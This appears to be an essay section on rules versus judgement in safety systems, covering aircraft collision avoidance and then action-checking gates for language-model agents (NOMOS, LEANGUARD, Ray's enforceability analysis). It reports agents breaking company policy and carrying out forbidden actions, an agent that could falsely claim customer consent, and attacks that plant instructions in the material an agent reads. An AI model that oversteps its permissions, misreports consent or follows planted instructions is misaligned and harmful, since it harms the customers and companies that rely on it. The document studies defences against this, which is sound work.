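Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) compared the two systems in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, using simulations with the same flight paths and pilot responses. They assessed safety by generating millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of American radar data, and alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy areas. A near miss means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

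| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, for every 100 that would happen with no system | 3.60 | 1.48 |
| Near misses caused by the system's own instructions, on the same scale | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Alerts | | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive instructions to climb or descend | | 28% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | | 53% fewer |
| Instructions strengthened partway through | | 6% more |

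(The paper gives 59% for alerts in its abstract and its summary of results, but 50% in one passage of the text.)

The safety result is stronger because it is based on a very large number of encounters and the difference was large. The alert figures are probably too favourable to ACAS X. Its designers repeatedly adjusted it after seeing how it did on the recorded encounters, then measured it on the same recordings. Those encounters were also in the collection because TCAS had issued an alert, so they provide little evidence about situations in which ACAS X would issue an alert and TCAS would not. People developing ACAS X simulated both systems, and simulated pilots are more predictable than real ones.

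The first table was much worse than the final one. It reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it would have given the pilots ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The designers had set the penalty for reversing too low. They raised it for the first reversal and made it infinite for any further one, which in effect is a fixed rule against reversing more than once.

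ACAS X took nine versions and fifteen months to reach the results in the table. That isn't comparable to the six years TCAS 7.1 took, because TCAS 7.1 was a finished product for airliners and ACAS X was a prototype being prepared for a test flight.

An earlier version issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the designers had not included such approaches in their model. They began work on a separate table for parallel runways. A category was also missing at Tempe, but from a rule rather than a model.

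ACAS X has also had some formal checking. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes an earlier proof that starts by defining, for each instruction, the set of situations in which following it is safe. The proof shows that the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe situation and the system gives a new instruction only when following it is safe. This depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts, and doesn't cover a crew that does the opposite of what it is told, as one did over Überlingen. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the system, so engineers still have to compare the entries in the real table with the safe situations.

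A better design on paper doesn't make it urgent to remove rules that work, and the rules in TCAS have lasted longer than their critics might have expected. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar, who helps to run the laboratory's air traffic control division, calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid". He says it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s. ACAS X was still being tested. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that after a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory. It also cites an FAA estimate that the risk of a midair collision had fallen by 90%, partly because of this kind of technology.

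Comparisons in medical diagnosis are harder to interpret. A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* compared DXplain, a diagnostic program, with language models. DXplain uses stored medical knowledge but doesn't consist purely of if-then rules. The study therefore compares knowledge organised by people with knowledge a model learned from text, and neither side's score shows how well a program like MYCIN would do.

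### Rules and judgement in language models

A language model can take instructions in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate them into logic. Its developer still has to choose between giving it firm rules and relying on its judgement. The AI company Anthropic addresses this choice in its 2026 constitution for its language model, Claude, and keeps a few fixed limits.

Clancey's point about tetracycline favours judgement, because somebody who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. Rules, however, let other people predict what the system will do and check afterwards whether it did it. Judgement may also vary from one conversation to the next, and a persistent user may talk a system out of a sensible decision.

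Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, provide some evidence for both sides. They had written rules to detect when an automated customer-service agent broke an airline's or a shop's policy. To test the rules, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a second opinion on 160 of the agent's actions, including a high share of suspected violations. The model and the rules agreed on only about half. The researchers then went through the 77 disagreements:

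- In 30, the model was wrong about a fact in the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancellation.
- In 43, the policy could be read in two ways.
- In three, the rules had missed a violation.
- One remained unresolved.

A rule that compares two times will not make the mistake about the deadline. A newer model would probably make it less often, but the developer would have to test the model to confirm that, whereas anyone can check the rule by reading it.

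Most of the ambiguous cases came from a sentence in the policy that requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change. When a customer said yes to a list of three changes, the rules counted this as permission for one and the model counted it as permission for all three. Under the rules' reading, 66.3% of the airline agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% under the model's. Writing a rule makes the answer consistent, but somebody still has to decide what the policy means.

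One rule wrongly blocked every change to a basic economy booking, including upgrades. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them move to a better cabin on the same flights. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. The language model, which was given the whole policy, identified the problem in three cases but misinterpreted the same policy sentence in a fourth.

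This suggests that fixed limits suit dangers for which a wrong permission does far more harm than a wrong refusal, as when the robot judges whether its path is clear. They also suit cases where people have a reason to argue for an exception, because there is nothing to argue about if the limit allows none. A developer should keep such limits few, since each will be wrong in some case that nobody foresaw. The limits should also forbid actions rather than demand results, because limits that only forbid actions can never contradict each other, as Weld and Etzioni pointed out.

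A limit that exists only in a language model's instructions or training has another weakness, because the model itself has to apply it. A separate program can instead check each action.

### Rules that check another program

Railways use this arrangement in interlockings, the systems that control signals and points so that two trains never get permission to use the same track. In Vienna's ELEKTRA interlocking, one program produces the commands and separate safety rules check them. A dangerous command can get through only if the program and the rules are both wrong about the same situation, which could still happen if both relied on one faulty track sensor.

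The checking rules can be much simpler than the program they check. Finding a good route for every train through a busy station is difficult, but recognising that two routes cross is easy. D2 is a similar check in the robot, and it works without any information about where the robot should go.

NOMOS, the system that Yu, Kim and Choi built, brings the idea to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a booking system. It turns a company's written policy into rules, and a small program called a gate compares every proposed action with them before the action takes effect. There are two types of rule:

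- A FORBIDDEN rule blocks an action while its condition is true. For example, it blocks a booking for more than five passengers.
- A PRECONDITION rule blocks an action until its condition is true. For example, it blocks any change to a booking until the customer has confirmed it.

FORBIDDEN and PRECONDITION rules differ most when a fact is missing. A FORBIDDEN rule, like the robot's original D3, then allows the action, while a PRECONDITION rule, like the revised D3, blocks it. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for anything that needs permission. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims, so the agent can't get an action approved by wrongly reporting that the customer consented.

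A language model drafts the rules, but 29 of its 79 drafts for the airline and 7 of its 53 for the shop could not work as written. One rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. An ordinary program found these faults by comparing each rule with a list of the tools and the information each tool accepts. It then repaired or rejected the faulty drafts and merged the duplicates, which left ten rules for the airline and five for the shop.

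When the researchers switched this checking off in a separate run, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules it produced could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so using a better model to draft the rules doesn't remove the need to check them.

Such a checker can miss a rule that runs correctly but means the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the draft rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations. In those that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

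### What the checks cost

Yu, Kim and Choi tested the gate with an agent based on a small open model. The agent attempted 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 shop tasks four times each.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Shop: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
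| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The gate clearly reduced violations, even on the generous reading of the customer's "yes". Part of the airline reduction came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate and 353 without it. It still completed at least as many tasks, because a forbidden change usually spoiled the task anyway. Neither difference in completion is statistically significant for a single attempt, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

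Most of the remaining violations were ones the rules did not cover. Of the 40 in the shop, 21 broke two parts of the policy for which NOMOS had produced no rule. As in the hospitals, a missing rule causes no error message.

The gate reduced the agent's usefulness far more in a different set of tests, where outsiders had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

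| Kind of work | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel bookings | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to none in banking and from 70.5% to none in messaging, by the tests' own measure, although the gate didn't stop every unwanted action. The loss of legitimate work differs between the two because of one rule, which lets the agent send money or messages only to recipients the user has approved in some way, usually by naming them. People who ask for a payment generally say whom to pay. In messaging, users often ask the agent to read a colleague's post and pass it on to the team, and the agent learns where to send it only by reading. The rule blocks these requests along with instructions from outsiders. The losses for travel and banking are small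 enough to be chance, but the other two are not.

The results call for some caution because the researchers work for the company that owns NOMOS and has not released its code. They also wrote the rules used to count the violations and the policies for the second set of tests. However, they did publish the rules that the gate enforced.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate. It allows an action only if some rule permits it, every requirement that applies is met, and no rule forbids it. It refuses the action if a fact is missing or garbled. The researchers wrote 45 rules for an airline, a shop and a telephone company with some automatic help, then corrected them by hand. They also proved mathematically that the gate's decisions always match the meaning of the rules.

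Agents based on five language models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without this gate and none with it. They completed 72.7% of their tasks without the gate and 68.9% with it, or 70.9% if the agent could see which rule it had broken. In another test, the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything, and they completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. This drop comes largely from the permissions, because success did not fall in the telephone tasks, which needed no changes.

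The proof doesn't guarantee that the agents obeyed the companies' policies, because the rules cover only part of those policies. A language model that reviewed the conversations found a violation in 5.6% of conversations with the gate, compared with 9.7% without it. Some of these may be false positives.

A company could also use a language model as the gate. Yu, Kim and Choi built one that read the whole conversation before every change in the airline tasks. The agent completed about the same share of tasks with this gate (47.2%) as with the rules (47.6%). Conversations took an average of 37 seconds with the model gate and 21 with the rules. The gate consulted the model 347 times in 250 conversations, while the rules needed no model. With a model that ran on the researchers' own computers, the agent completed the same task five times in a row in only 16% of cases, compared with 32% with the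 rules. For policies that people can turn into rules, the rules worked as well as the best model, with much less computation. The test does not show how the two compare on policies that nobody can state so precisely.

### Which policies a check can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out mathematically which policies a gate can enforce when it must decide before each action and actions can't be undone. The gate must never let a violation through or interfere with an agent that is obeying the policy.

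The gate can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite moment, so that the gate can block the action that would complete it. The gate must also be able to track whatever the policy depends on. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions, because the gate can keep a running total and block any payment that would exceed the limit. A rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws permission also meets both.

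The policy "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. An agent that has paid but not yet confirmed hasn't broken the policy, because it may still confirm. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. A deadline doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the gate can refuse an action but can't force the agent to send a confirmation. A gate could enforce the policy if the company changed it to require confirmation before payment.

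D2 can enforce the robot's policy "never move towards an unmeasured space", but no gate can ensure that every medicine eventually arrives. A gate also can't fully enforce the limit on standing in a fire exit. Ray's theory treats a refusal as having no effect on the outside world, which is reasonable for an email that the agent doesn't send, but not for a robot that D2 holds still in a doorway. A gate can refuse to let the robot enter, but once the robot is inside, only a rule that acts, such as D6, can end the violation.

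All this assumes that the gate has the correct facts. Some policies depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information, and a program will sometimes judge wrongly. Suppose 100 emails out of 10,000 contain personal information that the agent shouldn't send. A strict setting might miss two of them and block 990 harmless emails, while a relaxed one misses ten and blocks 99. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that the information available to the gate limits how far it can reduce both kinds of error. Once a gate makes the best use of that information, neither a cleverer rule nor a combination of models can reduce the misses without blocking more harmless emails, so any further improvement has to come from better information.

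Ray adds that such figures may not predict how the gate performs in use. A blocked agent may try something else, which soon leads to decisions that were not in the test. The only way to find out how the gate performs is to run it together with the agent.

The same trade-off would apply if the hospital gave the delivery robot a camera and a learned model to recognise people. The model would sometimes miss a person and sometimes mistake a coat stand for one. Its designers could limit the harm by letting the camera record a hazard but never remove one. A false alarm then causes a short delay. If the camera misses somebody, the distance sensor and D2 protect that person as well as they did before, as long as nobody has shortened the 1 m limit because of the camera.
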